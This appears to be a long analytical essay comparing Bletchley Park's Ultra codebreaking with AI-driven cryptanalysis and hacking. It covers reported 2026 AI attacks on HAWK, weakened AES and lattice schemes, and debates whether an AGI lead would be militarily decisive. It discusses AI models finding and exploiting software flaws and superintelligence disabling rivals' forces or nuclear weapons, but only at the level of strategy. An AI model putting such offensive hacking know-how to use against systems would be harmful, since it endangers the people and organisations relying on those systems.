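When asked about this in 1993, Hinsley replied that proper counterfactual history could not really take the bomb into account, though he thought the chance of its use against Germany was "quite high". His reason for leaving it out is weak, because the bomb project did not depend on Ultra, so a counterfactual without Ultra should still include the bomb. On the other hand, three months is a minimum, because nobody knows how many bombs Germany would have endured before surrendering.

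The estimate changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Landing in France | End of the war in Europe | Time Ultra saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinsley's argument in full | 1946 or later | 1947 to 1949 | 2 to 4 years |
| The Allies land in 1945 but advance slowly (HistoryNet) | 1945 | As late as 1947 | Up to 2 years |
| The Allies land in the spring of 1945 and advance as fast as they actually did | Spring 1945 | Spring 1946 | About 1 year |
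| Atomic bombs force Germany to surrender | Perhaps none | August 1945 or later | 3 months or more |

The speed of the advance matters as much as the date of the landing, but it is the part of the argument that Hinsley supported least. A saving of between three months and about a year seems more likely than two to four years. That is still a long time, given how many people were dying each month. Months are also an incomplete measure, because a longer war might have ended with atomic bombs on German cities in August 1945.

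### Force and substitutes

Keegan objects more generally to the claims for Ultra. Warner, reviewing Keegan's book *Intelligence in War*, quotes his thesis that "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts". Kahn had similarly called intelligence "a secondary factor in war" in 1991. In the Battle of the Atlantic, Keegan credits the merchant seamen who kept to their orders and the escort crews who fought back. By his count the Germans lost 713 U-boats, of which warships sank 240, aircraft 243, and the two together 84. But these totals cannot separate the effect of force from that of intelligence, because decrypts helped send some of those ships and aircraft to the right place.

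The Hoover Institution review quotes a more careful claim from Keegan, that intelligence may be "usually necessary but not a sufficient condition of victory". Hinsley could have accepted this, since a victory that required intelligence would not have come without it, at least not at that time. Even about the Atlantic, the two disagree less than they appear to. Keegan's argument is about who would have won there, and Hinsley also thought the Allies would have won eventually. He was estimating how long it would have taken them.

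The Hoover Institution's reviewer also complains that Keegan's method makes his conclusion almost inevitable. If a historian attributes the outcome of every battle to many causes, no single cause is likely to look most important. Warner adds that Keegan leaves out the intelligence that national leaders use to set strategy. Much of Ultra's value to the planners of the Normandy landing came from intelligence of this kind.

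The possibility of substitutes is a more serious problem for Hinsley's argument. He removes Ultra and leaves the Allies' other choices mostly unchanged, but governments that were losing more ships would have responded. Deutsch notes that in the second half of 1942, when the Allies could not read the U-boats' messages, the danger in the Atlantic forced General Eisenhower to divert American bombers from their main task of attacking Germany and, for a time, give priority to bombing the submarine bases on the French coast. So the Allies did try to make up for the missing intelligence, though their air campaign against Germany suffered. If losses had been heavier in 1941, they might also have sent long-range aircraft into the mid-Atlantic air gap before 1943.

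But some of the sources that would have had to replace Ultra relied on it, and would have been weaker without it. A decrypt of 5 June 1940 gave the British scientist R. V. Jones the clue to Knickebein, the intersecting radio beams that guided German bombers, and the British could then counter it. Ultra had also helped improve British field intelligence in Africa.

### Decisive in a battle, a campaign or the war

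Eisenhower, who commanded the Allied armies in western Europe, wrote in July 1945 that Bletchley Park had made a "very decisive contribution". He meant that it had saved thousands of lives and helped to defeat Germany sooner. Others use "decisive" more strictly and apply it only to something that changed the result. Several things can be decisive at once even in this sense. If a convoy only just escaped with the help of radar, aircraft and decrypts, it might have been lost if any one of them had been missing.

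| Claim | Who makes it | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra decided a battle | Hinsley, for El Alamein in July 1942 and Anzio in February 1944 | HistoryNet, which writes that few historians now consider it decisive in any major operation outside the Atlantic |
| Ultra decided a campaign | Hinsley, for the U-boats in 1941; Allan Millett and Williamson Murray, for the U-boats in 1943; Deutsch, for the Atlantic, Africa and Normandy | Keegan, for the Atlantic |
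| Ultra decided who won the war | None of these historians | Hinsley and Ferris |

Military historians Millett and Murray, quoted by HistoryNet, call the Atlantic in 1943 the only case in which "intelligence alone had a decisive impact on military operations". Hinsley was more cautious, counting Ultra as only one of several causes of the Allied success there.

Deutsch calls Ultra "essential to victory" in Africa, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his article. He also writes that Rommel would probably have failed even if the British had not had Ultra, and that the basic course of events was largely settled. On that account, Ultra could have determined when and how the British won in Africa, but it was not strictly essential to their winning.

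On the larger claim that Ultra won the war, Ferris told the BBC that "intelligence never wins a war on its own". Dermot Turing, a writer on codebreaking and Alan Turing's nephew, accepts Hinsley's figure of about two years. But in History Answers' *What if the Allies Hadn’t Cracked the Enigma Code* he stresses that this figure concerns the war's length, not its outcome, and points to the overwhelming strength of the American war effort. Bell (2001), in *Decoding History*, a review of a book about Ultra and the Atlantic, explains how the stronger claims spread. Historians had written about the campaign for nearly thirty years without mentioning Ultra. When the secret came out in 1974, they hurried to add it and often exaggerated its importance.

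## How AI leads in codebreaking and hacking compare

Historians disagree about how much Ultra shortened the war, but the evidence is clearer on why some breaks affected the fighting within weeks while others took months or had no effect. Six conditions explain most of the difference:

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| People can check the result at once | With the right Enigma settings, a message turned into readable German | Doubtful Tunny scores at first led staff to waste time on unpromising messages |
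| One method works many times | The bombes found Enigma settings more than 20,000 times | The captured naval keys ran out at the end of July 1941 |
| The target carries valuable information | Italian shipping messages gave sailing dates | German forces in France sent little of value by radio before 1944 |
| Forces are ready to act | Convoys could steer around U-boats in 1941 | Malta could attack few supply ships in early 1942 |
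| The opponent does not know | Germany blamed spies and radar for its losses | Britain discovered in 1942 that the Axis was reading American reports from Cairo |
| The opponent is slow to change | Germany left part of the old Enigma system in place at each improvement | Separate keys for each U-boat shut GC&CS out of most U-boat traffic by February 1945 |

These conditions come from looking back at one war, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a theory. The last two are also linked, because an opponent's ignorance of a break helps mainly by delaying a change of code or cipher. Rommel kept his Cairo source for a week after the Americans had confirmed the leak, because the attaché had not yet changed his code. The German navy's fourth rotor shut GC&CS out even though the navy did not know of the break.

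Laird (2026), in *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, makes a similar comparison but mainly emphasises organisation. He expects a powerful AI model without trained people around it to underperform, as a misused bombe would have in 1943.

### HAWK and the weakened AES

In July 2026 the American AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. A digital signature is a number that a sender computes from a message with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who sent the message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate in a search by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for "post-quantum" signatures, which even a quantum computer could not forge. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signature schemes now in use.

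Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Mythos found a faster attack. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest version from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Mythos recovered working keys for two test cases in a few hours on one server. If that took three hours, the same server would have needed about 23,000 years without the faster attack.

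The larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key sizes to restore the intended security, which would have removed much of the scheme's appeal. In June, Anthropic had told the designers about the attack. They confirmed the finding (Birch 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*) and withdrew HAWK from NIST's search.

The attack met the first condition well, since anyone could run it and see that the keys worked. But nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so the attack failed the third condition, and the designers could withdraw the scheme. The German navy, by contrast, had to keep new machines compatible with old ones across a whole fleet. A second team used GPT-5.6, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route, so Anthropic could not have counted on keeping the discovery to itself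 for long.

Anthropic's other July result concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher in which sender and receiver share a key. The version in question scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Mythos made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the defender to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The attack on the weakened cipher is therefore only theoretical, and nobody has broken the full one.

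The AES result was also much harder to check. Mythos found the improved attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. An attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, was easier to check because they could pick a random key and see whether the attack recovered it. GC&CS had the same advantage with Enigma. Anthropic expects that people will soon struggle to check AI's cryptographic results as fast as AI produces them.

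Mythos at first responded that AES was too well studied to have any easy weaknesses left to find, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for something new. Turing's colleagues had been similarly pessimistic about naval Enigma.

### The lattice results of November

NIST has already adopted two post-quantum standards that rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA provides signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose extra mathematical pattern makes them efficient. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found for solving some structured-lattice problems on a quantum computer.

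The algorithm's advantage appears only when the problems are large. Suppose an old attack takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power of 10 × (log<sub>2</sub> *n*)<sup>2</sup>. These formulas are only an illustration, but they show how a better method can be worse in practice:

| Size of the problem | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
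|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>640</sup> |
| 4,096 | 2<sup>4,096</sup> | 2<sup>1,440</sup> |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep this size at 256 and get extra security by adding more components. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed the work before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack would take vastly more computation against these standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. The new attack would need far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that an attacker would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

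The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, to choose the highest security level they could support, and to design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It also wanted NIST to adopt more standards with different mathematical foundations. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography.

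A computer had checked Anthropic's proofs, so there was little doubt that the theorems were true. Cryptographers still had to work out what the theorems meant for the systems people use. Hut 3 similarly had to interpret decrypts that were correct but unclear.

### The unpublished discoveries of December

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But that same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

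Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GC&CS's successor GCHQ, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was separate from the lattice work and concerned other algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

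On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had been testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

Neither the companies nor the governments have named the algorithms. Suspicion has fallen on elliptic-curve cryptography, which, like the older RSA system, lets two computers agree on a key or check a signature. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA had told operators to look for several algorithms, including the 256-bit elliptic curves that secure much of the web, but still accepted larger curves and RSA for now. He inferred that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts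 had thought.

His reading is plausible, particularly given the NSA's sudden hurry, but the list is weak evidence for it. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA had never approved any of the listed algorithms for national security systems, so the list might have looked much the same if the agency had only been repeating its rules. Another security expert, Bruce Schneier, wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves was broken, though he added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks "cracked" goes beyond what outsiders know.

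Valsorda also suggests that the attack may be so expensive that only a few organisations could afford it, which would explain how the NSA could be alarmed about a weakness that poses no widespread threat. This fits Whitehouse's expectation that exploiting the weakness would remain a matter for national security. But an expensive attack would be less useful than the bombe. One successful bombe run opened a whole day's messages on a key, but two computers on the web usually agree on a fresh key for each connection, so an attacker might have to repeat the attack for each one.

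This is the only one of the four results that might have given a government something like Ultra, because it concerns algorithms that protect real secrets. Everyone now knows that some weakness exists, but replacing the algorithms will take years. A presidential order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to protect key agreement on their most important systems, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 to finish the transition. Britain wants its highest-priority systems changed by the end of 2030.

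The replacement of encryption algorithms was already under way, whereas Germany had no such programme ready in 1941. Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already changing its algorithms.

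### AI hacking

Hackers usually look for mistakes in the software around an encryption algorithm rather than in its mathematics. When Anthropic launched its Mythos model, it showed that the model could find and exploit flaws without human help in almost every piece of software its researchers chose. Some of the flaws were in major encryption libraries, where programmers had implemented the algorithms incorrectly. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* reports that in June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models able to wreak havoc through hacking were "months away".

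Finding flaws in software is only part of breaking into a company's network. An intruder may also have to combine several flaws and avoid notice, so Anthropic's results do not show how often a model would succeed while a security team was watching for intruders.

Hacking and codebreaking meet the six conditions differently:

| Condition | A hidden weakness in cryptography now in use | AI hacking of a network |
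|---|---|---|
| People can check the result at once | Yes, if the attack is cheap enough to run | Yes, because the intruder either gets in or does not |
| One method works many times | Against every user of the algorithm, perhaps at a high cost each time | Until the owner fixes the flaw, though AI may quickly find another way in |
| The target carries valuable information | Whatever people send, including old messages that someone has stored | Whatever the network holds at the time |
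| Forces are ready to act | Analysts and commanders must use the information | The intruder can also disrupt the network directly |
| The opponent does not know | Listening to traffic leaves no trace | Intruders often leave traces |
| The opponent is slow to change | Replacing an algorithm everywhere takes years | A careful owner may take days, a careless one years |

Reusing a method may matter less in hacking than it did in codebreaking. GC&CS took months or years to develop a method, so it badly needed to reuse each one. If an AI model can quickly find another flaw, the attacker loses little when the owner repairs the first. On the fourth condition, hacking could have a faster effect than Ultra, because an attacker may be able to stop a factory's computers without waiting for aircraft to bomb it. The attacker still needs a reason to stop that factory on that day, and planning this takes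 people who understand the wider operation.

AI can also help defenders, who can look for flaws in their own software before an enemy does. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, said in ChinaTalk's July 2025 interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first side to use AI to find flaws has a "significant but perishable" advantage. It can repair its own systems or place hidden access in its opponent's. Britain's lead in breaking Enigma helped it much less with defence, and B-Dienst kept reading the Allied convoy cipher while GC&CS was reading U-boat messages.

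But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic wrote in July that language models were finding so many bugs that people were struggling to confirm, prioritise and repair them. Until repairs catch up, attackers who can find the same flaws have the advantage.

The gap had apparently done little damage by that summer. In July, CyberScoop mentioned a report that the overall threat level on the internet had not materially changed, despite all the bugs people were finding with AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers can still use any flaw that its owner hasn't fixed.

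### Publishing a weakness or hiding it

Britain kept its success against Enigma secret and benefited from it for years. This secrecy did little to weaken Britain's own security, because Germany relied on Enigma and Britain did not. Today governments, companies and private citizens on all sides use many of the same algorithms, so a government that hides a weakness in one of them to spy on others leaves its own people exposed to anyone else who finds it.

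A rival may soon find a weakness that one lab is keeping secret. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered the December weaknesses separately, and two teams had attacked HAWK by different routes. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the two companies' warning that "American labs are not the only research labs." If a rival has a 50% chance each year of discovering a hidden weakness, the secret has a 25% chance of surviving two years and about a 6% chance of surviving four, roughly the time left until the 2030 deadlines. The 50% is a guess, but even at 20% a year the secret would have only a 41% chance of surviving four years.

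The companies that found these weaknesses have disclosed them in two ways. For HAWK, Anthropic told the designers first and then published the whole attack, which was safe because nobody depended on the scheme. In December both companies warned the public through the government but withheld their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

A warning without details can still help rivals, and it can also cause panic. Valsorda published his inference about elliptic curves on the day of the NSA's announcement, so rivals may already have learned where to look from the advice on what to replace. The British took a similar risk whenever they attacked a ship that only a decrypt could have revealed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, is more worried that organisations that know too little will panic and rush to replace their cryptography.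 He fears that important systems will fail without the years of testing that preceded the year 2000 computer changes. Rob Joyce, the NSA's former cybersecurity director, whom Soghoian cites, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings.

Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was exploiting them. He has no evidence of this, and only people with access to classified information could say. If the NSA did know, an earlier warning could have avoided the present hurry. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal the security flaws it finds, but he believes the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover mathematical weaknesses in cryptography. He would like people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions.

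### Traffic that someone has stored

Most wartime decrypts quickly lost their operational value. A U-boat's position from two months earlier could not save a convoy, although old messages still helped GC&CS find cribs and build its indexes. When Germany changed a cipher, Britain therefore lost mainly the ability to read new messages.

Today a government can copy encrypted internet traffic cheaply, keep it for decades and decrypt it when a method becomes available. The NSA believes adversaries are already doing this, and warned in an earlier notice that it could be especially damaging for information that must stay secret for a long time. Bellovin notes that the agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while most people would not mind someone reading their shopping history after that long.

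How much traffic is at risk depends on how long it must stay secret, when an attack becomes practical and when the users change their cryptography. Suppose a rival has stored everything and can start decrypting it in 2031:

| How long a message must stay secret | Exposed messages if users switch in 2030 | Exposed messages if users switch in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | None | Those sent from 2031 to 2035 |
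| 10 years | Those sent from 2021 to 2030 | Those sent from 2021 to 2035 |
| 25 years | Those sent from 2006 to 2030 | Those sent from 2006 to 2035 |

Replacing the algorithm early completely protects orders that matter for a week, but it cannot protect long-term secrets already sent. For those secrets, the last two conditions in the wartime list matter much less to the attacker, who can still read the archive even if the opponent learns about the weakness and replaces the algorithm.

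Storage therefore strengthens the case for an early warning, because every month of delay adds to what a rival can eventually read. It also weakens the case for publishing the method, since publication would help everyone who has an archive. Warning the public while keeping the method secret, as in December, is a reasonable compromise until somebody else discovers the method. Signatures are different because an attacker gains little from forging an old type once receivers have stopped accepting it.

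Organisations can also prepare for the next weakness by using systems whose algorithms are easy to replace, which both the NCSC and the expert panel want. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also advises them to keep pace with cryptography that is developing faster than they are used to. Replacing algorithms faster would shorten the time in which new messages are exposed, but would not protect old ones.

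A government that suddenly gained access to a large archive could learn a great deal about its rival's diplomacy, spies and weapons programmes. The archive would be less likely to help it win a battle that week. The government would also have to find the important messages among a huge number of trivial ones. Hut 3 needed years of indexing to do this, although AI could now do much of the translating and sorting.

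## Whether the case supports claims of a quick, decisive lead from general AI

Finding a weakness in a cipher is a narrow task, whereas the boldest claims about AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people, and superintelligence, which would do it far better than anyone. Some strategists expect the first country with such a system to dominate its rivals within a few years or even months. The quick success against the U-boats in 1941 appears to support this view, although most earlier technologies took much longer to produce results.

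### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that this is normal for a general purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Electricity was one, and they think AI could be another. Factories took a generation to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to work out new layouts.

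A firm that adopts such a technology buys equipment, but it must also retrain people and redesign its work. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year (the numbers are invented):

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers retraining or redesigning the work | Units per worker making goods | Total output | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
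| 1 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 1.10 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.25 | 125 | 1.25 |

Measured productivity falls by a fifth and then climbs above its old level, which gives the curve its J shape. Over the three years the firm makes 304 units, only four more than it would have without the new technology.

The firm did not really become less productive in the first year. Twenty of its workers were building an asset, a better way of working, that the statistics leave out. In the third year the statistics err in the other direction, because they credit the whole gain to productivity when part of it is a return on that hidden asset. For one type of equipment, the error in the growth rate is

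true growth − measured growth = (*m* − 1) × *s* × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

where *m* is the value of a dollar of equipment once the firm has added the training and redesign, and *s* is the share of output spent on the equipment. If *m* is 3, *s* is 2%, investment grows by 30% a year and the stock by 10%, the statistics miss 0.8 percentage points of growth. If investment growth then slows to 5% while the stock still grows by 10%, they overstate growth by 0.2 points.

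In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher if the hidden assets connected with computer hardware and software were counted.

Strictly speaking, the J-curve describes a measurement error. A government at war cares more about the real delay behind that error, because a half-finished reorganisation does not help it fight.

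### Was Bletchley Park an exception?

The answer depends partly on when the clock starts. Shipping losses to U-boats fell sharply in July 1941, and there are several reasonable dates from which to count:

| Starting point | Time until July 1941 |
|---|---|
| Polish codebreakers work out the Enigma's wiring, around the new year of 1933 | 8½ years |
| Poland shares its methods with Britain and France, July 1939 | 2 years |
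| The first bombe arrives, March 1940 | 16 months |
| GC&CS starts to read naval Enigma almost currently, June 1941 | 1 month |

The one-month figure leaves out nearly all the preparation. For most of the two years after the Polish handover, Britain assigned mathematicians, engineers and radio operators to the work but got little military benefit, much like the firm in its first year. Two years seems the fairest measure of how long Britain took to turn the breakthrough into results at sea, which is still far less than a generation.

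Bletchley Park does not contradict the J-curve argument, because the bombe did one job and was not a general purpose technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect long delays from technologies that force firms to change how they produce things, and think that ordinary methods measure smaller innovations well enough. The Admiralty did not have to change how it fought, because it already tracked submarines and gave orders to convoys. A merchant captain needed no new ship or training to alter course. The army and air force had more to change, and the first air force key took ten months to affect a battle.

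The complementary investment was also fairly concentrated. GC&CS controlled the codebreaking and much of the interpretation, and its staff was tiny compared with the armed forces it served. But it depended on outsiders for intercept stations, machines and many of its staff, which caused constant quarrels.

Wartime Britain gave the codebreakers very high priority, though not unlimited resources, once they had results to show and a prime minister who read them. Even after Churchill intervened over the shortage of clerks in 1941, bombes and receivers remained so scarce that GC&CS had to ration them. The government could also direct civilians into the work, which a private firm cannot do.

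A peacetime defence ministry may find this harder. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary, told ChinaTalk that competitors replace companies that fail to adapt, but nobody starts another navy to replace one that fails. He thinks changing the armed forces takes determined civilian leaders working with open-minded officers. He also recalled that when IBM introduced the personal computer, the lawyers at his firm thought it would be great for word processing. People tend to use a new technology first for work they already do. Ultra was valuable even when commanders used it that way, which is a large part of why it had an effect so quickly.

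An AI system that finds weaknesses in ciphers or software might therefore produce military results about as quickly as the bombe did. If an army had to reorganise itself to use the system, the results would take longer, as they did when factories adopted electricity.

### The argument that an AI lead would be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and influential statement of the opposite view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He starts from the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this lopsided result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

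He then argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a two- or three-year lead in superintelligence would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq. Robot factories would build the newly designed weapons in huge numbers.

By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead would be worth only about five years. That alone would not support Aschenbrenner's further claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but he also suggests a sudden jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The leader might then shut down an opponent's forces by hacking them, before building many new weapons.

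IAPS's later *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a similar scenario, in which a country with a large enough lead interferes with its rivals' AI projects and builds a decisive economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Mitre (2025) raised a narrower version in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He asked what the government would do if a company's next model could supply the equivalent of a million top programmers, which could upset the balance between attack and defence in hacking.

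Aschenbrenner bases his military argument on the Gulf War and the atomic bomb, not on codebreaking. Laird does use Bletchley Park as a precedent for AI, but he draws almost the opposite lesson, calling its contribution "vital but not determinative" and warning against believing that a single secret capability can win a war. He also stresses that each side kept adapting to the other, and expects the same with AI.

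The Gulf War is good evidence of what a large lead can do once an army has the weapons and has trained with them, but poor evidence of how long that preparation takes, because the coalition had finished it before the war began. The record of the Second World War is more useful here. Good intelligence could not save Crete in 1941, but it probably helped to save Cairo in July 1942, when the opposing armies were closer in strength.

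### Why the first country might gain less

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AGI would help the country that has it but thinks people easily exaggerate how much. One reason is that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. If a general tosses a coin to choose between two roads, even a perfect AI that can defend only one of them will choose wrongly half the time. The political scientist James Fearon makes the same point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He adds that the AI could not know the result of the toss at least until the general sent his order.

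Ultra's great strength was that it could reveal the enemy's orders, so its users did not have to outthink Dönitz to learn where he had sent his U-boats. A country that used AI to read its enemy's messages could avoid the coin toss in the same way, so this objection is weaker against AI codebreaking and hacking than against AI generalship. But the messages it reads have to include the one that matters, and before Gazala the British found nothing in the decrypts about where Rommel would attack. A commander may also disobey his orders, as Rommel did in 1941 after the British had read them correctly.

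Weisiger's second reason is that each innovation leads the other side to look for a remedy. In Ukraine, as drones became more important, both armies invested in jamming equipment and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage also becomes an obvious target, so an army that relies on AI would need a constant supply of replacements. The war in the Mediterranean supports this point well. Germany's bombing of Malta removed most of the benefit of the shipping decrypts, although the Germans did not know that Britain was reading the messages.

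The sharpest disagreement is about nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could probably destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could strike back, by locating submarines and sending in swarms of tiny drones. Fearon replies that such an attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together beforehand. If an attack had 1,000 steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, and a single failure would let a missile through, it would succeed only 37% of the time. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons or hide some in places that missile defences do not cover.

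The Bletchley Park case does not support Aschenbrenner's argument on this point, because Ultra was useful without working every time. A convoy that avoided the U-boats was a gain even if they found the next one, but a country that attacked an enemy's nuclear forces and missed a few weapons could lose several cities in retaliation.

Fearon comes closer to the wartime case when he concedes that an AI could greatly help conventional forces in the short run if it could disable an enemy's communications and sensors while keeping intruders out of its own side's systems. He does not know whether this is realistic. He also accepts that early users of AI may seize or hold territory of lesser importance, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh.

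### Organisations as the limit

Even a brilliant idea for a weapon needs factories, training and what Fearon describes as thousands of small decisions, often among people who want different things. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a similar view of society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform a great deal, but think that people and organisations will set the pace. For example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a starting point and ask how to make the trials faster too. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise describes the US-China contest as a marathon to spread the use of AI, rather than a sprint to AGI.

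Britain's failure to use its decrypts in Norway and France closely fits the view that organisational limits delay the benefits of a technical lead, but the much shorter delays of 1942 fit it less well. A country fighting for survival may overcome such limits much faster than hospitals or drug regulators would in peacetime.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Bletchley Park had both kinds of task. Hut 6 could check its settings at once, but Hut 3 had no such way to check whether a general would understand a signal or what a change in radio traffic meant. If the gap persists, AI would speed up Hut 6's kind of work more than Hut 3's.

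Commanders must also decide how to use the technology. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, advises the US military to combine AI with things the AI model does not supply: large numbers of weapons, deception, resilience to hacking, and "mission command", in which a superior sets the aim and subordinates choose the method.

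### How long the lead lasts

Suppose one country gets a powerful AI system six months before its rival, and each then needs ten months to reorganise its forces. The leader will be ahead on the battlefield for six months, starting ten months after it gets the system. But the rival can prepare while it waits. If it then needs only three months after getting the system, it will be ready in month nine, a month before the leader.

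Danzig told ChinaTalk that people tend to exaggerate the gaps between countries and that followers catch up fast. He added that even a short gap can be critical if the leading country knows how to use it. That seems right, and it makes preparing to use a lead as important as being first.

Britain had years to learn because Germany could end the British lead only by properly changing its own ciphers, not by catching up in codebreaking. An AI lead is easier to lose because a rival can build or steal a similar system. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms.

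The lead might instead grow. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes a simulation with two main outcomes. Either technology spreads and the follower catches up, or feedback passes a threshold and a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance. That feedback might come, for instance, from the leader's systems learning from user data or from its profits paying for more infrastructure. The report covers economic rather than military power, but economic dominance could lead to military power.

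Codebreaking had its own feedback loop, in which each day's decrypts helped staff break and interpret later messages. But the loop was fragile, as the loss of the U-boats' key in 1942 showed, and it never spread to the rest of the British war effort the way AI might spread through an economy. The wartime case therefore does not show whether an AI lead would fade or grow.

The case is also weak evidence of how a rival would react to a lead it could see. Germany had no reason to bomb Bletchley Park because it did not know what happened there, whereas AI companies announce their best models. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. A government that believed it was about to fall permanently behind might attack first, even if it was wrong.

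### If AI does the supporting work

The best reply to the economists is that AI could make much of the complementary investment itself. Bletchley Park had to recruit clerks, translators and analysts, but Aschenbrenner imagines automated workers in almost every job. In the firm example, if AI did three-quarters of the retraining and redesign in the first year, only five workers would have to stop making goods, and output would fall to 95 instead of 80.

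How much this would have helped Bletchley Park varies from job to job:

| What Britain needed | What AI could supply | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks and typists | Nearly all the sorting and decoding | Very little |
| Translators | Fast translation and expansion of abbreviations | Checking damaged names against other evidence |
| Indexes | A search of every stored message at once | Waiting for the enemy to send the missing facts |
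| Analysts and advisers | Drafts, comparisons and estimates | Earning a commander's trust |
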